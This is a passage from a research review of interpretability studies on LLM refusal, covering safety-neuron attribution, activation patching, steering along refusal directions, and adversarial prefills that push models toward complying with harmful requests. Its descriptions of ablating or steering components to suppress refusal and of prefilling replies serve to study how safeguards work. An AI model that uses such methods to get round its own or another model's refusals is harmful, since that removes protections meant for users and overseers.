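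The choice of text mattered more for the Base model than for the SFT model. When the method compared Base with DPO, the neurons it selected on Base's own text recovered 86% of the average gap between the two models, while those it selected on DPO's text recovered 73%. On HarmBench, the difference was 4.4 points. When the method compared SFT with DPO, using SFT's own text was also better on all four benchmarks, but by only 0.2 points on average.

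Whether Base's text or DPO's text gave the better neuron lists depended on which model received the patch, even though the lists themselves were the same. When the researchers patched the SFT model with neurons found by comparing Base and DPO, the lists from DPO's text did better than those from Base's text on all four benchmarks, by 0.9 points on average. The length or variety of Base's replies hardly explains the reversal, since it would have helped Base's lists in both models. A simpler explanation is that a list works best in a model whose writing resembles the text used to make the list. The SFT model has learned to answer as an assistant, so its replies are probably closer to DPO's than to Base's.

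The table also shows the separate effects of the text and the model pair. With DPO's text held constant, switching the pair from SFT and DPO to Base and DPO improved the patched Base model by 0.2 points on average. Switching the text from DPO's to Base's then improved it by another 2.0, so most of Base's gain came from the text. In the SFT model, the pair had the larger effect, at 0.9 points compared with 0.2 for the text.

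On this reading, a model's own text helps most when its replies differ greatly from the other model's, and helps little when they are similar. Chen and colleagues did not measure how different the replies were, and two patched models are too few to establish a trend. But the pattern would explain why refusals borrowed from the 7B model appeared to do no harm when Wei and colleagues scored Llama2-13B-chat. The two conclusions are compatible, since another model's text can find useful neurons even if the model's own text sometimes finds better ones.

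### Neurons from the end of the prompt

The appendix also compares token positions for recording activations, including the last token of the prompt, before any response exists. The first two rows below repeat the main method, with activations from the SFT model's replies. All the lists appear to come from comparing SFT with DPO.

| Positions used | Patched model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs | Average |
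|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Base | −7.16 | −5.46 | −4.73 | −8.28 | −6.41 |
| Reply | SFT | −12.02 | −12.24 | −7.96 | −7.56 | −9.95 |
| All prompt tokens | Base | −4.19 | −6.30 | −2.62 | −1.19 | −3.58 |
| All prompt tokens | SFT | −9.23 | −9.27 | −2.95 | −3.09 | −6.14 |
| Last prompt token | Base | −1.77 | −0.83 | 4.51 | −1.52 | 0.10 |
| Last prompt token | SFT | −11.34 | −11.61 | −7.99 | −6.91 | −9.46 |

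In the SFT model, neurons from the last prompt token recovered 85% of the average gap to DPO, nearly as much as the 89% recovered by neurons from the reply. In the Base model, they recovered only 27%, compared with 69% for neurons from the reply.

The list that failed in Base worked well in SFT, so it can't be mostly noise, even though 200 prompts provide only 200 last tokens, against 40,000 positions in the replies. Perhaps guidance at the start of the reply is enough for a model that already writes like an assistant, while Base needs it throughout. The list may also have failed in Base because it came from a comparison that did not include Base. Comparing Base with DPO at the last prompt token would help separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not report that test.

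Using all the prompt tokens gave the SFT model its worst results, even though it supplied more positions than using only the last token. At most of those positions, the model is still processing the user's words, so a change in activity there may have little to do with the reply.

The plots for the other two model families show that the finding about token position is less general than the finding about text source. Chen and colleagues say that neurons from the reply give more stable results overall, but that Gemma-7B behaves unexpectedly, possibly because of its architecture.

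Activity at the last prompt token can also predict a harmful reply without showing which neurons cause it. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at that position to predict whether the reply would be harmful. It averaged 79.4% accuracy on four benchmarks it had not been trained on. A classifier using 1,500 random neurons from the same layers reached 78.8%. Patching random neurons had no visible effect, so far more neurons carry information about the reply than can change it.

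### How much weight the comparison can bear

Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for either table. Each score is an average over 200 prompts, with one reply per prompt. The model wrote each reply by always choosing the most likely token, up to a limit of 128 tokens. If the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible given the two examples above, each average has a standard error of about 0.7. The difference between two averages would then have a standard error of 1.0 if they were independent, and probably less here because both conditions use the same prompts.

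By that standard, the differences of 0.1 to 0.4 points for the SFT model are too small to interpret. The 4.4 points for Base on HarmBench are probably real, and the 1.3 points on BeaverTails could be chance. Own text did better in all eight of the relevant comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because they involve only two pairs of neuron lists, each tested on four benchmarks. A new set of 200 prompts for finding the neurons might change all four results for a pair at once.

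Other experiments in the paper give some reason to expect stable lists. When Chen and colleagues repeated the SFT and DPO training with five random seeds, the lists overlapped by more than 95%. But this measures the effect of randomness in training, not that of choosing different prompts or replies.

The tables are also limited as evidence about refusal, because a refusal, a harmless answer and a change of subject can all get low cost scores. The patched Base model may therefore have become safer without refusing more often. Patching did not visibly damage the model's general language ability, since its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 5.1 to 5.6.

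If the experiment were repeated on refusal, the result would also depend on the method used to detect refusals. Li and colleagues, who tested whether different safety datasets lead to the same weights, checked keyword matching and GPT-4 against a person's labels on 100 replies from each of four models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Keyword matching scored between 0.70 and 0.93, with its lowest score on Gemma, and GPT-4 scored between 0.88 and 0.98.

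Patching also differs in direction, because it adds the DPO model's activations to a less safe model. This tests whether the neurons are sufficient to make that model safer. It does not test whether the DPO model would stop refusing without them, since other neurons could take over, as other pathways apparently did in the Llama-2 attention-head experiments.

### Comparisons on refusal itself

More recent experiments measure refusal directly, but vary something other than the author of the response. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared several scoring methods on four instruction-tuned models. They scored rows of the weight matrices (each row produces one output of a layer) by their effect on a refusal margin computed from the logits at the last token of the prompt. They contrasted matched harmful and harmless requests to remove effects common to all prompts.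 They then set the selected rows to zero and measured how often the altered model refused.

Rows selected by the attribution methods increased refusal of requests involving hate and crime and caused little refusal of harmless requests. Random rows from the same layers did not have this effect. So components that change refusal can be found using a score from the end of the prompt, without any response text.

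Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients shared only a small fraction of their top rows, yet using either list increased refusal. Which method worked better depended on whether the model was a Llama or a Qwen. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient, but do not claim that any of them is necessary.

This redundancy affects how to read the Llama2-7B tables. Chen and colleagues report how well each list worked but not how much the lists overlapped, as do Wei and colleagues for full and shortened refusals. A small overlap would matter to someone who reads a list as an account of how the model refuses, though hardly to someone who wants to make the model safer. A test of text source should report both how much the lists overlap and how they affect new replies.

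Consistency also doesn't establish which list is right. In a separate test on ordinary text, Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B with an adapted version of Wanda. The rankings from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.9998. But when they removed the 30% of rows this method rated least important, perplexity rose to about 360,000, compared with 66 for a ranking that combined the two attribution methods. In the refusal experiments, the most consistent method lowered refusal when it was supposed to raise it.

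The choice of prompts can change which neurons a method lists, even when the method uses no responses. SafeNeuron, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, scores a neuron by how much the model's internal representation of a harmful request changes without that neuron. The researchers used ten sets of requests to produce ten lists. Depending on the model, 48% to 62% of the neurons on at least one list were on all ten. After the researchers removed the neurons that also ranked high on ordinary requests, this share fell to 14% to 19%.

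For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine of the ten sets came from the same collection. The remaining overlap fell by 23.7% when the set from elsewhere was added last, but by 3.3% when one of the other nine was added last. This is a good reason to keep the requests fixed when testing the source of the replies.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, which offers another way to vary the position. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracted a refusal direction either at the end of the user's instruction or at the end of the model's reasoning, then used it to steer the model away from refusing. With the original reasoning left in place, the position made little difference, as steering reversed up to 39% of refusals with the direction from the end of the instruction and 43% with the one from the end of the reasoning.

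The reasoning text made a much larger difference. When the experiment suppressed the reasoning entirely, steering with the direction from the end of the instruction raised compliance to 70%, 31 points higher than with the saved reasoning. The unsteered model had written that reasoning, so it was off-policy for the steered model and already contained arguments for refusing, which made the intervention look much weaker. But suppressing the reasoning also removes a step the model normally performs, so the difference does not show what the steered model would do if it wrote its own reasoning.

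## How models process their own text and text written by others

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a list of neurons seemed to work best in a model whose writing resembled the text used to produce the list. This may be because a model's internal state differs when it reads text it would not have written. Researchers can test this by giving a model text from several authors and comparing its predictions and activations, without ranking any components.

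### Entropy on a model's own answers

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey measure how uncertain a model is about each next token. They use entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens have half each, and 2.3 if ten tokens share it equally. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 98% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. When a model samples text at temperature 1, its average surprise should equal its average entropy.

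Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-67B, Yi-1.5-34B and Gemma-2-27B. Each model then read all five sets of answers by teacher forcing, as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If authorship made no difference and the five results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 3,125.

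Testing every pair of models was important because some models may write more predictable prose than others. If Llama's answers were just easy to predict, all five models would have had low entropy on them. The paper describes entropy as three to four times lower on a model's own text, although the gap varies greatly with model size. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, but this larger difference is harder to interpret because the texts also differ in subject and format.

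The researchers presented the answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or with no chat format. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three cases, and the gap between its own answers and the others was largest in the assistant's turn.

To isolate the effect of the turn, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) changed only the role label on the same text. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representation of a message in the assistant's turn was distinct from its representations in the user's and system's turns. The model did not need to have written the message. A model may therefore process a saved refusal in the assistant's turn partly as it processes its own text, whoever wrote the refusal. Scoring the refusal without the chat format would also remove this effect.

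The system prompt also affects how a model processes its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama write under eight personas, including a pirate and a scientist, and read each text under all eight. Entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. This suggests that refusals collected under one system prompt and scored under another are somewhat off-policy, even though the same weights produced them.

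### Surprising tokens and abandoned plans

To find out why entropy is lower on a model's own text, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether unexpected tokens make the next prediction less certain. They took a fixed context, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's predictions, and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly fit a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprise of the appended token, and H is the entropy of the prediction it came from. The slope a was similar for chat prompts and web text, and in both, a more surprising token led to a less certain next prediction. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative for chat prompts. When a token is exactly as surprising as expected, S equals H and the first term is zero, but the negative β still lowers entropy at the start of a chat reply.

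This could explain part of the gap between authors. If a model nearly always opens its refusals with "I can't", it will assign a very low probability to "Regrettably" at the start of a saved refusal. Its predictions for the next few words will then probably be less certain than they would be in its own refusal.

Sampling temperature may also contribute. Even in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, entropy fell during generation at low temperatures because unsurprising tokens accumulated in the prefix. It stayed roughly flat at temperature 1.

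A text can also be off-policy because it answers a different prompt. The researchers asked the model to describe haggis and took the opening of its reply, "Haggis is". They then asked it to think of any food and used that opening as a prefill, meaning text placed in a model's response before it starts to generate. The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the original request. This happened for all eight topics they tried, whereas in the base model the entropy was lower.

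Their explanation is that the chat model has largely settled on a topic before it writes the first token. Across 50 replies to each open-ended prompt, it covered fewer topics than the base model. A stock refusal paired with many different requests might conflict with the model's plans in the same way, for example by citing the law where the model would have cited privacy.

### Different directions for the same quantity

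Entropy describes only the output, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked for differences inside the network. They sorted the internal states at one layer by a quantity such as the surprise of the latest token, and averaged the states with similar values. The averages formed a curve through activation space, running from low to high surprise.

The first comparison was between the base model reading web text and the chat model reading its own chat replies. The curves for the same quantity pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged close to zero across all 80 layers.

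That comparison changed the model and the format as well as the author. A control experiment kept the chat model and the conversation format fixed, and replaced the assistant's turns with text from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions were still nearly at right angles to those for the model's own turns. When the chat model read web text, its directions were fairly similar to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities.

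The control is the strongest evidence here that the source of a text affects a model's internal state. But a 3-billion-parameter model probably writes worse answers than a 70-billion-parameter one, so the quality of the text changed along with its source. Using text from a model of similar ability would be a cleaner test. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well the curves kept their shape. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the main text gives 0.2 to 0.5, while an appendix gives at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at one layer.

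For attribution, a change in the direction that represents surprise could matter more than a change in entropy. A neuron responds to particular directions in its input. If it responds to the direction that represents surprise in the model's own text, it may barely react to surprise in text written by others, and ablating the neuron on that text would have little effect.

A representation can carry information without influencing the output. The researchers tested for influence by steering, or shifting the model's activations along one of the curves. Steering across 0.93 nats on the entropy curve changed the actual output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Steering along the surprise curve had a much larger effect, roughly as large as the change in surprise it represented. Among the differences between the model's own text and foreign text, the evidence of an effect on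 what the model predicts next is therefore strongest for surprise.

A model's predictions can also shift without changing its answers. Li and colleagues asked six models questions unrelated to a message's source, such as which number came last in the message. The models answered at least 93% correctly whichever turn contained the message, even though the role label changed their next-token predictions.

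### Model size and training stage

Models of about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no entropy gap, meaning they were about as certain on other models' text as on their own. The gap grew with each of the four size classes that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. Many studies of refusal components use much smaller models, and Chen and colleagues compared text sources in models of about 7 billion parameters. Tests on small models may therefore understate how much the source of the text matters in large ones.

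The comparison texts may explain some of the trend. They always came from the same five large models, so a 2-billion-parameter model's own answers were compared with answers from models more than ten times its size. If large models write more predictable prose, the comparison would hide any advantage a small model has on its own text.

Other measures of how models treat their own text vary less regularly with size. Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.42) between a model's total parameters and how far it distinguished its own turn. Two models with 9 billion parameters made the distinction at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion did not make it at all. The author of the text played no role in that test, so the finding does not contradict the entropy result, but it is a reason not to treat size as a reliable guide.

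Training also affects the gap. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, each on its own text and on text from the five large models. The table shows where entropy was lower on a version's own text.

| Version of OLMo-3 | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or with no chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Lower | Higher |
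| After preference training (DPO) | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed text, so a model does not need on-policy training to respond differently to its own writing. The researchers suggest a feedback effect in which training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its text contains fewer surprises, which makes it even more confident.

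These results could complicate attribution methods that compare two stages of training, such as Chen and colleagues'. If their DPO training also changed how the model handles its own writing, some highly ranked neurons may reflect that change and have little to do with safety. Nobody seems to have checked this, and Chen and colleagues' DPO training, which aimed at harmless replies, may differ from OLMo-3's.

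### Asking a model whether it wrote the text

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models mostly failed when asked whether a reply was their own. When asked to name a text's author, they chose models from the GPT or Claude families 97.7% of the time, and most of the ten rarely named themselves. A model's internal state may still differ between its own text and text written by others, because the entropy gap and the model's explicit answer seem to come from different mechanisms.

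Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence for this in Llama-3.1-70B. They told the model that the start of its reply might be a prefill, and asked for a verdict after it had answered. For prefills on five topics, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the stored activations for the user's prompt with those for a prompt that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

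The replacement worked even when it was made after the reply was complete, just before the model analysed its answer. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with its original plan only when someone asks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models check their earlier intentions against the text. The part of the replacement along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect. A model may process a refusal it didn't write differently from its own, even when it fails to identify the refusal as someone else's.

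Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, separated what models report from what they do. To avoid confusing recognition with refusal, they used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then prefilled text favouring the other option and let the model continue.

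A prefill counted as detected if the model later said that some of the text was not its own, and as resisted if the model's final answer did not follow the prefill. When the prefills took the form of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of them and resisted 48.6%. It never said that an unaltered reply was not its own, so its balanced accuracy at detection was 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

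Detection accuracy and resistance were barely correlated (0.08) across all models and types of prefill, and they depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded a prefill, the odds that Opus would detect it rose by a factor of 4.7, with no clear effect on resistance. When the prefill argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32, but the odds of detection rose by a factor of only 1.7.

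On questions about ethics and AI safety, Opus resisted 86.8% of the reasoning prefills, but its detection accuracy fell to 52.7%. A model that returns to refusing after a compliant opening may therefore be reacting to the content without recognizing that it did not write the opening.

A model can also score well on detection by noticing incidental formatting rather than recognizing who wrote the text. For 97% of the reasoning prefills it detected, Opus explained its detection by citing an unusual structure, mainly a visible tag that marked the start of the reasoning. The tag is probably not the only clue, because the paper's examples of unaltered replies contain it too.

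A second artefact came from Inspect, the evaluation software. When Inspect reloaded saved GPT-5.2 replies, it sometimes added tags that the tested model received but a person viewing the transcript could not see. Opus mentioned these tags as evidence that the text was not its own. On everyday chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was slightly lower with the tags, but that difference could be due to chance because each condition had only 47 transcripts.

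Attribution on saved responses carries the same risk, because the researcher also stores text and loads it back into a model. A missing space or stray tag could change the model's state for reasons unrelated to who wrote the refusal. To check for this, a researcher can save some of the model's own replies, reload them, and confirm that every token and its probability match the original run.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave ten open models harmful requests, prefilled the openings of their replies, and then asked each model whether its reply was intended. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still described an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters were clearly more likely to describe their ordinary replies as intended than their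 prefilled ones.

In six of these larger models, removing the refusal direction brought that difference close to zero. Removing random directions also reduced it in several models, though usually by less. Disowning a reply and refusing a request therefore seem to share some mechanisms. If the model would disown a saved text, components that respond to the mismatch could be listed as refusal components.

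### From a different state to a different score

These experiments give good evidence that a reference response can put a model in a different internal state than its own text does. None of them ranked refusal components, so they do not show that the ranking would change. For example, if a reference response doubled every component's score, the ranking would stay the same.

Scores based on the likelihood of the saved words, such as SNIP, are likely to change unequally because they saturate. A component that adds 1 to only the saved token's logit scores 0.01 if that token has a probability of 99%, but 0.9 if it has a probability of 10%.

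Suppose another model wrote a 50-token refusal, and the model under study gives 45 tokens a probability of 99% and the other five 10%. Component C adds 1 to the logits of the five less likely tokens, and component D adds 1 to the logits of the other 45. C scores 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and D scores 45 × 0.01 = 0.45, so C looks ten times as important.

If we replace the five unusual tokens with the words the model would normally write there, and the other probabilities stay the same, C scores −0.5 because it lowers the probability of the usual words, while D still scores 0.45. The numbers are invented, but they show how another author's phrasing could dominate a ranking. Text by another author would affect Wanda scores only by changing the activations.

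A researcher can check for this problem by comparing the average surprise of a reference response with the model's average entropy while reading it. The two should be about equal over many replies that the model sampled at temperature 1. If surprise is much higher, the reference contains many words the model would be unlikely to choose. The same comparison would be useful for the two datasets, written by different authors, behind Wei and colleagues' set difference, and for text that researchers have edited inside a model's reasoning.

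The effect on refusals could be smaller than on the answers Asvin G. and Lindsey studied. Their 20 questions were harmless and open-ended, which leaves room for each model's style, whereas many chat models refuse with similar stock phrases. To test this directly, researchers could have two large models refuse the same requests, then score each model's components on both sets of refusals. They could then ablate the components that score highly on only one set and count how often the altered model still refuses when it writes new replies.

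## Interventions made while the model writes

Researchers can find out which components affect a model's replies by altering components and keeping the alteration in place while the model generates text, as Chen and colleagues did with dynamic activation patching. Several studies from 2026 intervened on refusal in this way, and one compared the outcome with that of a single pass through the network.

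### One pass and every token in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model complies with some harmful requests in languages such as Hindi or Tamil that it refuses in English. To find out why, they computed a harm direction, the difference between the model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on matched harmless ones. In the middle of the network, this direction was nearly the same in every language. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.90, so the model seems to detect harm whichever language the user writes in.

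Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at layer 10 during one forward pass and followed the log probability of a refusal token through the remaining layers. They measured this probability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer.

| Layer | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
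| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

A rise of 1.70 nats makes a token about 5.5 times as likely. Most of the rise had disappeared by layer 14, and at the output the refusal token was less likely than without steering. Steering several layers in the same pass didn't make the refusal token more likely at the output either.

With the direction added at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in the Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). It also refused 4% of the harmless requests. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of cases, so most of the effect came from the direction itself and not from the disturbance of adding a vector. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal develops during generation and is not determined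 by a single pass.

If they are right, attribution on a single pass can miss a lot. Measuring at the output would have given the harm direction a score of zero or below, even though the direction changed most of the replies.

### Dose and position as other explanations

The two experiments differ in their outcome measure as well as in whether the model writes. The single-pass experiment used the log probability of one token, while the other used a verdict on a generated reply. Kompella and Mahajan do not state where they read the log probability, which matters in a reasoning model. Sarvam-30B starts its reasoning straight after the prompt, so a refusal word is extremely unlikely there even if the model refuses several paragraphs later. The output value of −38.39 corresponds to a probability of less than one in ten quadrillion, which would fit that position. If they read it after the reasoning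 instead, the model had already written that reasoning without steering, and one push at the end had to overcome all of it. Either way, the result does not show that a single push leaves the eventual answer unchanged.

Repeated steering is also a larger intervention. Each push was about 27% as long as the model's usual internal state, and a reply of 300 tokens receives 300 pushes. Later tokens can attend to all the altered states before them, so the pushes could add up inside the network even if the words stayed the same. The random-direction result does not rule this out, because it shows only that many pushes in an arbitrary direction do little.

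In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found that steering briefly often kept much of the control that steering throughout the reply gives, with less damage to general abilities. They steered four models on five tasks, starting at the last token of the prompt and stopping after a short span, sometimes after a single token. This worked even for the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. They also give conditions under which steering strongly at one position approximates steering more weakly at several.

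These results make it more plausible that refusal develops during generation, as Kompella and Mahajan propose, because brief steering can affect text written much later. They make it less plausible that the steering must be repeated, as the same account holds, because Sarvam-30B might also have refused after being steered once if it had gone on to write a full reply.

Where steering is applied may matter as much as how often it is applied. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares steering at prompt and response positions in models that fill in a whole reply over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. Steering only the prompt tokens produced most of the change in refusal, and steering the response tokens added to it. The comparison with Sarvam-30B is loose because the diffusion models were steered in every round.

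There is also some evidence that the text matters separately from the dose. *Beyond a Single Direction* applied steering at every token position, yet most refusals remained when the saved reasoning stayed in place.

Three further tests on Sarvam-30B would help separate these explanations:

- Steer only the last token of the prompt, then let the model write its full reply. Frequent refusals would show that repeated steering is unnecessary.
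- Steer every position of a saved piece of reasoning by teacher forcing, then measure the probability of refusal at the start of the answer. A large rise would show that the dose works without any change in the text.
- Steer the model while it writes its reasoning, then feed that reasoning to the unsteered model and let it write the answer. Refusals here would show that the text carries the effect.

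So far, the evidence for the claim about generation comes from one model and a small sample, about 43 harmful requests judging by the width of the confidence interval. Kompella and Mahajan repeated other parts of their study on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they ran that model without written reasoning, so they could not test this claim on it.

### Attribution scores in the same model

Kompella and Mahajan also used two attribution methods to find which parts of Sarvam-30B raise the logit of a refusal token. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most layers contain an attention block and a block of experts. Direct logit attribution counts only what each block adds to the logit directly. The other method multiplies each block's activation by its gradient to estimate the block's total effect, including through later blocks.

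| Block | Direct logit attribution | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17 experts | −3.0 | near 0 |
| Layer 18 experts | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Layer 18 attention | −2.0 | −8.9 |

They say the methods agree, since both show the experts in the last layer promoting refusal and the attention block opposing it. But the largest term under direct attribution, for the layer 17 experts, is close to zero under the gradient method. They regard that term as a typical artefact of direct attribution near the output. The results differ more clearly on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where direct attribution gave attention almost no role, while the gradient method found an attention block that opposed refusal (−10.2) as strongly as the main expert block promoted it (+10.2).

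Interventions during generation showed that the scores had the right signs but did not predict which change would be useful. Halving the output of the layer 18 attention block made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and only one of 35 harmless requests was affected. Cutting the block's output to a quarter worked less well, as the model refused 37% of the harmful requests and perplexity nearly doubled. Doubling the output of the layer 18 experts, which had the highest positive score, more than doubled perplexity and degraded the replies.

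The scores for individual heads did worst. Two rankings agreed on four heads in the layer 18 attention block, but editing or removing top-ranked heads left the refusal rate between 0% and 6%, compared with 3% without edits. The test is weak because most replies reached the length limit before the model gave an answer. If the result holds, either the head scores are wrong or other heads in the block can do the same work.

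### Wording or decision

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found neurons that strongly affect how a model words its refusals but have much less effect on whether it refuses. Their target is the gap, at the first generated token, between the logits of refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry" and those of compliant openings such as "Sure". A neuron scores high if it can move this gap and its activity changes when the researchers slightly alter the prompt. The method needs two forward passes per prompt and no response text.

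In Qwen3-4B, removing the 50 highest-scoring neurons out of about 350,000 reduced the gap by 57% on 200 new harmful prompts. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When the model replied to 520 harmful requests without the 50 highest-scoring neurons, Liu and colleagues labelled only three replies as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced the stock phrase "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a statement that the act was illegal and unethical. Although the 50 would look like refusal neurons from the change in the gap alone, they behaved much like component A in the one-token example, which shifted probability between two ways of refusing.

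The gap predicted behaviour well in unaltered models, where its sign matched the generated behaviour on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts, but poorly once the ablation changed the wording.

However, the ablation may have weakened refusal more than the three compliant replies suggest. Liu and colleagues labelled another 96 replies as unclear, and some of these began with the title of a requested article or the opening of a story. The unclear and compliant replies together made up 19% of all replies. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, they also removed 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B and reported that 12 of 14 refusals changed to compliance, based on replies of up to 60 tokens. The prompts differed, but the labelling is the most likely reason for such a large discrepancy, because a rule that detects only stock refusals would count the warnings as compliance.

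Phrasing affected the labels in the main experiment too. Liu and colleagues report that seven replies about suicide became firmer refusals after the ablation. In their example, "I am unable to provide" became "I cannot provide", and the label changed from unclear to refusal.

The neurons the method found also depended on which token the researchers used in the score. Lists from two random halves of the prompts shared 47 of 50 neurons, but replacing the refusal token with another left an overlap of only 30%. Liu and colleagues consider this appropriate because a different target defines a different circuit, but it is a problem for anyone looking for the neurons behind refusal in general. The result is also some of the most direct evidence that the wording of a reference can change the list, although the researchers changed only a single token, not a whole response.

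Position made an even larger difference. Liu and colleagues made separate lists for each of the first four tokens of a stock refusal. Any two lists shared only one to five of their 50 neurons, so scoring a whole saved refusal would blend lists that have little in common. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the lists made the model comply with 14 of 16 requests, while removing any of the other three had no such effect. When all four were removed, the model complied with only one request. In a Qwen model, removing all four led to compliance with 15 requests, compared with at most six for any single list. The Llama result suggests either strong interactions between the neurons or, again, unreliable labels.

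Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured wording and decision separately in ten models that process both images and text. They labelled each model's own replies as refusal or compliance and looked for neurons whose activity at the end of the prompt distinguished the two. They then set each of these neurons to its average value on harmless prompts and kept those for which this change lowered the probability of a refusal opening.

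This gave 48 to 130 neurons per model. The models then wrote new replies with all of these neurons held at their average values on harmless requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The refusal rate fell by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same collections, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different collection. On a third set, which included only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused, it fell by 8 to 87 points. The size of the effect therefore depends as much on the requests as on the neurons.

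Li and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected the decision to refuse or only its wording by comparing GPT-4o's judgments of which replies were refusals with a count of replies containing stock refusal phrases. On 200 requests from a different collection, the number of Gemma-4-31B replies containing these phrases fell by 47 (23.5 percentage points), but GPT-4o found only four fewer refusals, so most of the change was in the wording. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the two measures fell by similar amounts (22.5 and 21.0 points), which points to a change in the decision.

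They summarise this as a ratio, dividing the fall in judged refusals by the fall in stock phrases. On the text-only requests in the third set, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. A value above 1 can occur when a reply still contains "I'm sorry" and then complies. Li and colleagues think eight of the ten models show an effect on the decision. But one of the eight has a ratio of 0.37, so stock phrases fell nearly three times as much as refusals.

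The ratio for the same neurons can vary with the requests used. Gemma-4-31B's was 0.09 on one set of requests and 0.97 on the other, so the same neurons can appear to control wording in one test and the decision in another. The judge's instructions also matter. This study instructed GPT-4o to count a warning without usable harmful content as a refusal, and by that rule most of the 296 warnings from Qwen3-4B would also be refusals.

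### Redundancy as a rival explanation

If scoring components on saved refusals and on the model's own refusals produces two different lists, one text may have led to the wrong components. But both lists may be right if several sets of components can each produce a refusal. Small accidents in the scoring may then determine which set ranks highest.

The two attribution methods that Eswar and colleagues compared produced mostly different lists. Only about 6% to 11% of each list appeared on the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Both methods used the same prompts, so the source of the text cannot explain the difference.

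Removing the rows on either list still raised refusal, and the choice of rows mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rows selected by one of the methods raised refusal of hateful requests to 81%, compared with an average of 27% for random rows in the same layers. For medical requests, the figures were 77% and 0.3%. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had only learned to begin its responses like refusals could pass the test, because their score uses the openings of refusals and their classifier is sensitive to the same phrases. They argue that this is unlikely because the effect carried over to a benchmark with 45 other categories of request.

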